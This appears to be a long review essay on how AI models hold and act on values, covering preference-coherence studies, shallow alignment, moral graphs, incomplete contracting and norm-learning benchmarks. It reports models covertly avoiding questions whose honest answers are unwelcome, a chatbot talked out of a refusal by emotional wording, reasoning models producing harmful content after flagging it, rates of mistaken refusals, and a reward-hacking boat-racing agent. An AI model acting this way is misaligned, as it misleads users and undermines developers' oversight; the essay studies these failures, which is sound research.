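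Choosing between sentences isn't much of an action. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose one of two questions and answered it. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a behaviour Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. The size of the effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. A developer who checked only whether a model's answers were honest could miss this, because the model might truthfully answer every question it is given but avoid the awkward ones when it has a choice. This matters little in an ordinary chat, where the user decides what to ask, but more for a system that chooses its own tasks.

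Even choices with consequences can reflect surface features. Wang and colleagues took text that models write when they can write anything, and used a language model to work backwards to questions that could have prompted it. The models preferred these questions over the others, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a preference for "leisure". But the models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have chosen these partly for their style. Wang and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that different models state almost identical values but often don't act in line with them.

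### Habits without deliberation

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that models fall short of the norms their developers intend because training on preferences gives them habits of response, but not the ability to weigh conflicting norms. The usual norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness mostly agree, but a user can make them conflict by asking for something dangerous in a way that makes refusal seem unhelpful, such as claiming to need it for a debating competition.

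People also face conflicts of this kind, and Millière uses Ross's account to describe how they resolve them. A prima facie duty counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. Someone who has promised to meet a friend, and could prevent a serious accident by being late, has two such duties. She can compare how much each matters in the circumstances and conclude that she should prevent the accident. People don't always manage this, and fraudsters take advantage by posing as colleagues with an urgent deadline, so that an employee's wish to help will override the rule against sharing a password. But a person with time to think can ask what would happen if she refused, or whether she could help in some other way.

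Millière argues that ordinary language models have no equivalent process. Training rewards particular responses to particular kinds of prompt, and when two habits conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which one the model follows. Suppose the pharmacist asks a chatbot to reword a log so that nobody notices her colleague's error. The chatbot refuses, but agrees when she adds that a good friend would do it and that the matter is urgent. The danger to patients hasn't changed, so on Millière's account the extra words only strengthened the habit of helping.

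He cites several findings that fit this account. In one, RLHF mainly changed the first few words of a model's replies to sensitive prompts. In others, a small amount of further training, sometimes on harmless examples, brought back harmful behaviour. Developers can train a model to resist each new trick, but he compares this to whack-a-mole.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can still fail to act on the norms they recognize. Millière sets four requirements for genuine deliberation about norms. A model should detect conflicts between norms even in unfamiliar situations, judge how much each norm matters there, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on the result. He tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and found that it sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then produced the harmful content anyway. In another case, it set out the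 dangerous information in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer.

These failures show that R1 did not meet his fourth requirement reliably, but not that it had no capacity to weigh norms. An employee who falls for one fraud may still be able to think about security. To test for that capacity, a researcher would need to change the facts as well as the wording. If the chatbot's advice changes when the pharmacist sounds more desperate but not when the dose becomes more dangerous, it is following a habit. If its advice changes with the dose and not the tone, Millière's description fits it poorly.

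He also discusses deliberative alignment, a method that moves in the direction he wants. OpenAI used it to train its o1 model to reason about written safety policies before answering. The model then gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer legitimate requests. Simply refusing more often would have reduced harmful answers but increased mistaken refusals, so this is some evidence that o1 had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. In one test, it still failed 28 per cent of the time against the most effective attacks. Developers have since replaced both o1 and R1 with more capable models, so these failures do not show how often current systems make the same mistakes. They do show that skill at mathematics and programming did not automatically bring skill at weighing norms.

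### Coherent preferences in larger models

If a model had only a patchwork of habits, its choices should often contradict one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that in large models they seldom did. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a formula that gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

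P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 1, a model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are. The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

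This is good evidence that models don't choose arbitrarily, but it is weaker evidence against Millière's argument. Preferences can be coherent and still depend on a surface feature. For example, a program that always picked the option with more words would never produce a cycle, and the formula would predict its choices almost perfectly. A consistent ranking of outcomes also doesn't show that a model can tell which norm matters more in a new situation.

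Some of Mazeika and colleagues' other tests are more demanding. They compared a model's utility for an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, with the average of its utilities for the possible winners, weighted by their chances. The two were closer in more capable models, which a simple preference for longer sentences wouldn't produce. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the study's rankings of nationalities did not persist once models could answer that they were indifferent. Coherent answers under a forced choice may therefore make the models' preferences look stronger than they are.

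The result also depends on what researchers compare. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) put moral dilemmas to models and counted how often they chose one of Schwartz's values over another. Models including GPT-4o chose tradition over conformity 70 per cent of the time and conformity over stimulation 80 per cent. If each value had a fixed strength, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, they should have chosen tradition over stimulation about 90 per cent of the time, but they chose each about half the time. The study attributes this to cues in the dilemmas. That could mean the models lack stable values, but a person's choices might show the same pattern if the dilemmas about tradition and stimulation involved higher stakes than the others.

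### Would more of a good thing change the choice?

A stricter test is to change one outcome in a way that should make it better. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, each version with more of whatever made the outcome attractive. For example, the versions might range from a hospital preventing a few dosing errors to preventing all of them. The researchers compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers preventing a few errors to some other outcome, it should also prefer preventing all of them to that outcome.

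On average across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5 per cent of ladders stayed in order when compared with another statement. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. They could therefore identify the better version, but didn't apply that ranking consistently when comparing it with something else. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, coherence did not rise with model size, but reasoning improved it at every size.

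| Model | Ladders in order, without reasoning | Ladders in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The 59.5 per cent sounds worse than it is, because one small dip makes a ladder fail. If each of the six steps were in order 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 60 per cent of ladders would pass. But the test is too lenient on a model that always or never chooses the ladder's outcome, which passes without responding to the improvements. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did so well. Its choices changed little from one version to the next, and with reasoning it had the smallest share of ladders with a clear upward trend. It had also written the ladders, which could have given it an advantage.

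Models were most coherent about human life and other species, and least coherent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. If so, models are least coherent on the subjects where a developer would most want to know a model's values.

The finding about size is evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale, but it is not conclusive. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models when the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The GPT-5.4 comparison covers only three models, and Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train smaller models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. More capable models probably contradict themselves less often in simple comparisons, but it is much less certain that they apply the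 same priorities when the details change. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) observes that Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. If the inconsistencies depend on context instead, averaging them away would hide how context changes a model's choices, which is what a user most needs to know.

### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60 per cent of the time. But these are still questions about what the model prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences would affect its work on other tasks.

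The researchers first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

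The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But when Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to do their best, the entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent against entries with no cause attached, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models could therefore write better or worse, and the promised outcome could affect how well they wrote, but their own rankings of outcomes did not.

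This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a coherent ranking as evidence of a goal the model pursues. It fits Millière's account quite well, since the models responded to instructions and to signs of harm, which training targets directly, but not to their own stated priorities. Another explanation is that the models didn't treat the sponsor as real, but that would make the effect of harmful causes harder to explain.

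The result is also compatible with good values. A conscientious pharmacist fills every prescription with equal care, whether or not she likes the patient. She still has preferences, but they are more likely to affect the advice she gives a friend. The same may be true of models. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study in which Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A preference that doesn't affect a chatbot's translations could still affect its advice to the pharmacist about her colleague.

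## Can descriptions rich in context represent values better than scores?

Scores, labels and rankings leave out most of the situation in which someone made a choice. Anthropologists try to keep it by describing at length what people did and what it meant to them. Some alignment researchers want to represent values in a similar way, although Smart and colleagues found very few papers that did this.

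### A wink and a twitch

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed that a wink and a twitch can be the same rapid movement of the eyelid. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses his example to explain two kinds of description. A thin description records only the movement, and measuring the eyelid more precisely would not show whether it was a wink or a twitch. A thick description adds the intentions and conventions that distinguish a wink from a twitch or from a parody of someone else's wink.

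The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied Ryle's term to cockfights in Bali. Two owners would bet equal amounts even when one bird was clearly weaker, and a man might stake a large part of his annual income on a single fight. Geertz argued that the bets were about allegiance and saving face, though they were a foolish way to make money. A researcher who inferred the men's values from the bets alone might conclude that they loved risk or couldn't tell which bird was stronger.

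A hospital's records can also lack context. If a pharmacist doesn't report a colleague's error, the records show only that there was no report, not whether she was protecting a friend or feared punishment.

### Language as the remedy

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, argue that large organisations rely on thin descriptions because they can't process anything else. They draw on the political scientist James C. Scott, who wrote that a state needs standard measures to make its population "legible". If it asked everyone what they wanted, the answers would be too varied to use. Hospitals, for example, aim to improve health, which the World Health Organization defines as including mental and social well-being, but they track length of stay, readmissions and deaths. These measures make patients comparable by leaving out what illness means in each patient's life.

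Until recently, only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so nobody could use them for millions of cases. Kommers and colleagues think that language models could now do part of this work. This partly answers the critique of NLP, because they attribute the problem to converting language into numbers and see language as the remedy. As early evidence, they cite research on "dog whistles", phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a hostile message for some. Language models can sometimes tell the coded use of a phrase from the ordinary one, which is similar to telling a wink from a twitch.

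Kommers and colleagues' most concrete proposal builds on qualitative coding, a standard method in social science. A researcher writes a detailed definition of what to look for, such as how people's punctuation changes when they are enraged, and trained coders score each text from 0 to 3. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a language model could write a new definition for each situation and apply it, while professional coders check a sample. Anyone can read the definition behind a score, but the result is still a number, so the proposal departs less from metrics than the paper's title suggests.

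Under this proposal, a language model can speed up the writing but not the fieldwork, which according to Schmer-Galunder usually means spending one to three years taking part in a community's daily life. Given only the hospital's error log, a model can still write a convincing account of why a pharmacist kept quiet, but most of it will be guesswork. To make the account more accurate, the hospital would have to record what its staff say to one another. Such records would also make the descriptions dangerous, because, as Kommers and colleagues acknowledge, a state could use this kind of analysis to police what its citizens think.

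### What a thick model of value contains

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, also call for "thick" representations, but they want more structure, whereas Kommers and colleagues want less standardisation. They define a thick model of value as a structured representation that takes a position on what counts as a value or norm, without deciding which values people should hold. They compare it to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but leaves its content open. Such a model can include the reason for a value, its links to other values and the social role it belongs to. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction:

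1. A value must have a certain subject or form. For example, it might have to be part of living well, which would exclude mere means such as acquiring wealth.
2. It must have a connection to real situations or practices. A norm, for instance, must be one that a community accepts, which a passing trend is not.
3. It must pass a basic test of fitness, such as remaining useful from many people's points of view, as honesty tends to.
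4. It must improve on another value, perhaps by correcting an omission or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should come first.

A preference ranks options without including the reasons for the ranking. A slogan such as "Family Values" can express a concern for children's welfare or just show which political side someone is on. Even a sincere principle can give too little guidance. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the concepts without the answers.

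Edelman and colleagues use social media to show how information about values is lost. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system records this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Suppose two people each spend two hours a day on a platform, one talking to her sister abroad and the other scrolling and wishing he could stop. The system records two hours of engagement for both, so the difference between them can't be recovered from the company's revenue.

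A richer representation would preserve the difference, but the company might not want to use it, since it earns money from both people. Kommers and colleagues report that at least one large platform claimed to have changed its algorithm to favour "meaningful" interactions, and that critics questioned whether it had only replaced one superficial metric with another. Edelman and colleagues therefore want institutions to change along with AI systems.

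The restrictions are also less neutral than the comparison with grammar implies. Schwartz's theory treats control over resources as part of power, so wanting wealth for its own sake counts as a value in his theory but perhaps not in a thick model. Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Building a moral graph

The most developed example is the moral graph. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested it on 500 Americans. OpenAI funded the trial, which Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) first reported in *OpenAI x DFT*. All three researchers also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, so that paper's praise for the method is not independent.

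They use "value" in a narrower sense than Schwartz does. For them, a value is a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing, and that matter to her for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant in which to catch up with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second reflects a value. The method works as follows:

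1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. The user is a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, or someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If she replies with a slogan, it asks about a similar choice in her own life, or about someone she admires, and what that person would pay attention to.
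3. GPT-4 summarises her answers on a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. If an earlier participant has produced essentially the same card, she sees that one and confirms whether it represents her.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the person in each became wiser.
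5. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. They label it with a context, such as advising someone in distress.

To count as wiser, the second value must make the first unnecessary in that context, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with other concerns. In the parenting case, participants agreed that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser. Both values are aimed at a sense of achievement, and the story presented curiosity as the better way to reach it. Participants did not agree on whether igniting curiosity was wiser than fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph has no arrow between those two.

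The cards can separate values that a broader term groups together. "Honesty" became several cards, including one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence and another about choosing words that the listener won't misunderstand. A hospital could therefore use cards to separate the forms of benevolence that favour reporting an error from those that favour keeping quiet, which a single number for benevolence can't do.

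To find the best value for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A card gains more from an arrow if the card at the other end has a high score itself. In a simplified version with the usual setting of 0.85,

score of a card = 1 + 0.85 × (total score passed on by cards with arrows to it)

A card with several outgoing arrows divides its score among them. Suppose a hospital's staff produce four cards: "stand by your colleague", "spare her embarrassment", "talk to her honestly" and "make it safe to admit errors". The first two cards each have an arrow to the third, which has an arrow to the fourth. The first two score 1 each, the third scores 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7, and the fourth scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.7, or about 3.3. The fourth card has the highest score even though it has only one incoming arrow and the third has two. Klingefjord and colleagues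 compare this to finding a job candidate by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

The method can find a good idea that few people thought of, but it can also give one arrow a lot of influence. If the last story in the example was misleading and the staff would have rejected the move without it, the fourth card should have scored only 1.

### What the participants thought

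The 500 participants matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 75.2 per cent had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two groups of 300 people through the method Anthropic used for Collective Constitutional AI, in which people submit short statements and vote on them. The moral graph did better on all the questions they compared.

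These results are encouraging for such divisive topics, but they mostly measure satisfaction, and people may enjoy a personal interview more than voting on a list of statements. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. In an appendix, they treat the same figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a different claim, since someone can think the positions are fair and still prefer their own value.

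The judgements of wisdom are the weakest part of the evidence. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by also telling each story in reverse. If participants agreed that moving from curiosity to discipline was wise too, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's skill at writing stories. The researchers also point out that the graph contained only one small cycle, but 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, so a graph with 100 arrows offers few opportunities for cycles to form.

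When participants chose values that would be wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are too general to be informative about any one situation. Software had already selected cards similar to the participant's own, which would make a difference between the two rates harder to find.

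There was some evidence, from one value on one topic, that the graph can draw on relevant experience. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but fell slightly in a count of direct votes, as the researchers had hoped.

### From the graph to a trained model

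Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work. They suggest that a developer could look up the winning card for a context and have people or a language model rate replies by how well they follow it, or could use the order of the cards to produce pairs of better and worse replies for a reward model. Either way, the rich description becomes a score before the model learns from it. The developer would at least have a record of the reasons, so someone who disagreed with a reply could trace it to a card and to the judgements that ranked that card first.

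The researchers' organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, later released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a model that marks the parts of its replies inspired by a particular value. It was trained on artificial conversations in which a language model had worked out what deserved attention in each situation. Its documentation doesn't mention the participants' graph or report any test results, so the release provides no evidence that training on people's values cards improves a model's behaviour.

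The evidence that models benefit from learning reasons is better. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a 2026 study of MSM, a method in which models learned from documents explaining why their values mattered. Average misalignment fell from 54 to 7 per cent in one model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another. Deliberative alignment, the OpenAI method that Millière discussed, reduced it only to 14 and 48 per cent respectively. The documents had to link values to behaviour explicitly, because including both in the training data was not enough.

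This weakens Edelman and colleagues' claim that ordinary text is too unstructured for reliable reasoning about values, since explanatory documents evidently helped. But the study tested whether models act on the values they are given, not whether a description captures what any group of people values.

### Can anyone extract a value from a practice?

Schmer-Galunder argues that values emerge from what people do together and are not properties that a researcher can extract from behaviour. On this view, a 15-minute interview with one person is the wrong place to look for values, however good the questions or detailed the answers. The Balinese men's allegiances existed partly through the betting, so a list of each man's values would leave out much of what made the bets matter.

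She also warns that measuring a practice can destroy it. Her example comes from the same book by Scott that inspired Kommers and colleagues. In the eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees that were easy to count and harvest. Production rose and other countries copied the method. But the new forests lacked the undergrowth, insects and leaf litter that had kept the soil healthy, and generations later they began to die. Kommers and colleagues want to make meaning legible to large systems, but this example suggests that legibility can itself do harm. They mention a version of this objection, citing the theorist Karen Barad, but don't resolve it.

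A hospital could easily repeat the foresters' mistake. Suppose its pharmacists talk frankly about their errors at the end of each shift. If managers start scoring these conversations for openness, the pharmacists may pretend to be open at work and talk frankly only outside it. A thick description might make the scoring more accurate without preventing this.

The claim about extraction is harder to accept in its strongest form, because it would count against anthropology too. Readers who have never been to Bali can learn from Geertz's account of the cockfight why the men bet as they did. People can describe values that arise in practices, though we should expect a description to go out of date as the practice changes and to reflect the interests of whoever wrote it. Schmer-Galunder makes a similar criticism of her own discipline, which developed many of its concepts in the service of colonial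 administrators and imposed categories on people who had no part in choosing them. She wants the communities that AI affects to have more authority over how others interpret them.

In one interview from the moral graph trial, a participant who considered abortion to be murder received a card titled "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that ChatGPT would then help Muslims and Buddhists follow religions she believed were false. GPT-4 replied that her card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but the trial was meant to build a shared target, and her value did enter the graph. She eventually accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The published card omits that condition, so it is a poor record of her values, though it may well be a better rule for a chatbot than the one she wanted.

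### Checking a description

Comparing two accounts of life on a ward is harder than subtracting one score from another. Kommers and colleagues accept that an act can have several meanings and that no single interpretation is the correct one. This makes descriptions hard to combine and hard to check, though checking is not impossible. The people described can say whether they recognise themselves, and some interpretations imply predictions. For example, if pharmacists keep quiet because they fear punishment, reports should rise when the hospital stops punishing people, but the change should make much less difference if they keep quiet out of loyalty.

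A language model might also write a good description without understanding it. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that using the same words as people does not prove that a model has the same concepts. They cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The speaker's behaviour fits several meanings, including a rabbit, part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life. Similarly, a young child who believes that a tall glass always holds more than a short one can use the word "more" fluently, but will disagree with an adult about how to share out the juice.

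Quine's argument also applies to people, but Rane and colleagues reply that people have bodies and experiences in common, so they have better grounds for assuming they mean the same thing. Kommers and colleagues set aside the question of whether models really understand language. That is reasonable if somebody checks what the models write, but errors can be harder to notice in polished prose than in a bare number. Kommers and colleagues themselves worry that a system could apply one culture's standard everywhere while appearing sensitive to context.

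A researcher could test for this by keeping an act the same and changing its context, as in Ryle's example. She could give a model two accounts of a pharmacist who doesn't report an error, identical except that in one the hospital has just dismissed someone for reporting. If the model explains both silences as loyalty, it is ignoring the context. Passing the test would show that the model can use the facts it is given, but someone who knows the ward would still have to decide which facts to include.

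## Can norms and institutions guide AI where a list of values runs out?

A hospital could carefully describe one ward to its AI assistant and still leave out a case that comes up the next day. People who write contracts can't anticipate every case either, and they have found ways to manage this. Some researchers think AI developers could use the same methods, so that a system whose instructions don't cover a case would use the norms and institutions around it as a guide, as an employee does.

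### Contracts with gaps

Suppose a buyer promises to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday. The agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Economists call such a contract incomplete, because a complete one would specify what follows from every action in every possible situation.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give several reasons nobody writes complete contracts. People can't foresee every situation, and planning for the ones they can foresee takes time and money. A court may not be able to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a judge to fill it.

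Reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's performance, have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets that gave points without finishing the race. A better formula would have fixed the problem in that game, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mismatches as routine and largely unavoidable.

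The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers would say that her contract includes an implied term about breakages. A fixed rule against disturbing the room wouldn't work as well, because the vase's importance depends on the situation. People may not care about the vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but the patients may care a great deal if they believe it is sacred.

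Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful, and to count that as a cost. One way to write this is

value of an action = designed reward − λ × probability that the community condemns it

where λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the short route past the vase earns the robot 2 extra points and λ is 5. If the probability of condemnation is 0.9, the expected penalty is 4.5 and the robot goes around. If patients are waiting and the probability falls to 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the robot takes the short route. The formula adapts to the circumstances, but someone still has to choose λ. With a λ of 2, the robot would break the vase in both cases.

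Another of their lessons from economics, which doesn't depend on a theory of norms, is that strongly rewarding workers for the tasks an employer can measure draws effort away from the tasks it can't. This is an argument for paying teachers a fixed salary rather than paying them for test scores. Similarly, a hospital that rewarded its AI assistant for keeping the number of error reports low would discourage honest advice, which the hospital can't measure. It might do better to leave the number out of the reward.

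One objection is that sanctions work on people because people have something to lose, whereas a model has no wages or friends. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties seem hard to apply to AI, but reply that people also internalise penalties. Even very young children criticise others for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game they have only just learned. A designer could build in something similar by attaching a loss to predicted disapproval. The model would then learn about the norm from a sanction, which would not have to hurt it. But the developer could remove this penalty by setting the loss to zero, whereas an employer cannot stop a worker's neighbours from shunning her.

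### Social, economic and contractual help

Stanczak and colleagues apply the idea to language models and look for help in three places: social norms, economics and law.

Their example of a social gap is a model that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region where alcohol is prohibited or socially unacceptable. The suggestion could serve values on almost anyone's list, such as pleasure and friendship. The model lacks normative competence, the ability to tell what a community treats as appropriate in a given context. A current chatbot that knows where the user lives may well avoid this mistake, since people write a lot about alcohol laws. Changing norms are harder to keep up with. Many employers saw remote work as unprofessional before the COVID-19 pandemic, and a model trained mainly on older text could still give advice based on that view.

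Economics offers ways to weigh one group's interests against another's. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, but Stanczak and colleagues warn that this standard can protect an unfair status quo. Suppose a model's quality is scored 9 for one group and 2 for another, and retraining would change the scores to 6 and 4. The Pareto standard gives no reason to retrain, because the first group would lose. Adding the scores also favours the old model, by 11 to 10. Multiplying them, which economists call Nash welfare, favours the new one by 24 to 18, and so does looking only at the worse-off group. The formulas make the choice explicit, but a developer still has to decide which to use. They also assume that a score of 4 means the same for both groups.

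The contractual methods include both documents about a model, such as published accounts of its performance and limits, and principles that developers use in training. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. The model uses it to criticise and rewrite its own replies, and to judge which of two replies is better. Developers use these comparisons for further training. Stanczak and colleagues also put debate in this group, because it resembles a trial.

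Developers have already trained models with constitutions, but Stanczak and colleagues write that nobody has properly explored whether existing collections of social norms improve alignment. They deliberately leave out technical details, so much of their paper is a research agenda. They also warn against taking the contract metaphor literally, because a contract has clearly defined parties, whereas a chatbot affects many people who never agreed to anything. Treating alignment as a contract to complete can also leave designers in charge of completing it. They want people who work in education, health care and justice to keep revising the behaviour of the models they use.

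### Living together without shared values

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) go further and question whether alignment is a useful aim for a whole society. They think this aim encourages a search for values that everyone would share after enough reflection. In their view, people disagree too deeply for argument to resolve their differences, and societies survive because they manage conflict through means such as norms, courts and legislatures.

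In their theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is subject to a norm when a whole community of strangers has a convention of sanctioning it. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, and people can state them as rules. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People can't state these precisely, but they still recognise a breach.

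Suppose a hospital's staff usually thank people who report errors and go quiet around people who hide them. Reporting is then the norm, whether a particular pharmacist reports out of honesty, fear or habit. A newcomer can follow the norm without sharing anyone's values. Bicchieri's account starts from what people expect of one another, which an observer can't see. An observer can at least see some sanctions, so a definition based on sanctions is better suited to a machine that has to learn by watching.

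Leibo and colleagues suggest that people mostly choose what to do by continuing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. They offer this as a useful model without claiming that it describes what people are really like. On this basis, they reject a single standard of behaviour for all AI systems. A system designed to suit every audience may please none of them, and a comedy-writing assistant should act differently from a customer-service assistant.

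They also argue that language models have solved some of the problems that worried earlier researchers. In 2016, researchers wondered how a cleaning robot could learn to throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a mobile phone. A language model can already predict which of the two somebody is likely to want back. The same reply weakens the vase example, because a robot controlled by a current language model would probably avoid a vase. But this reply doesn't cover norms that are missing from the model's training data.

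The theory is a good answer to the complaint that alignment researchers assume one set of values for all of humanity. But it still needs people to agree on something, because a court can settle a dispute only if the losers accept its decision or someone can force them to. Leibo and colleagues recognise this when they write that any decision about a shared AI system creates losers, and that society has to keep those people engaged. They are probably right that keeping them engaged is easier than getting everyone to agree about abortion or religion.

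### Tests with hidden norms

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts a model in simulated group chats with unstated norms to test whether it learns from sanctions. Another language model plays the other members. In one scenario, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, so a newcomer who offers sympathy breaks the norm. Jacniacki and Bilski present the study as a direct test of the claim that models should learn what is appropriate from sanctions.

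Six models each took part in 1,000 chats. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course about 84 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 80 per cent, compared with 58 to 72 per cent for four open models. Direct criticism led to a correction 80 per cent of the time, while mockery did so only 61 per cent of the time. An apology shows that a model noticed the disapproval, but not that it worked out the norm.

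Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also counted how often other members had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it. For Claude and Gemini, more demonstrations were associated with fewer later breaches (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24), while the open models showed no clear relationship. The two stronger models may have learned from example, but the same correlation could arise without learning. A model whose habits already fit a norm will tend to break it late, after more demonstrations, and rarely after that. Habits clearly mattered, since the models complied 99 per cent of the time with norms of informal address and only 64 per cent with norms of formal address.

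*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the norms arbitrary so that habits and prior knowledge help less. A newcomer moves around a grid that represents a place such as a café, where it has to order at the counter and then leave. The other agents follow a hidden rule, such as which door to use or what shape the queue should take. Any agent that breaks the rule is marked with a red cross for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to act on its final belief about the rule in new situations. It succeeds only if it completes its errands without breaking the rule.

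| Newcomer | Success in the same layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, a small open model | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. This is also relevant to the objection about sanctions, because a language model can't lose anything by getting a red cross, yet it usually followed the norm once it had been told it.

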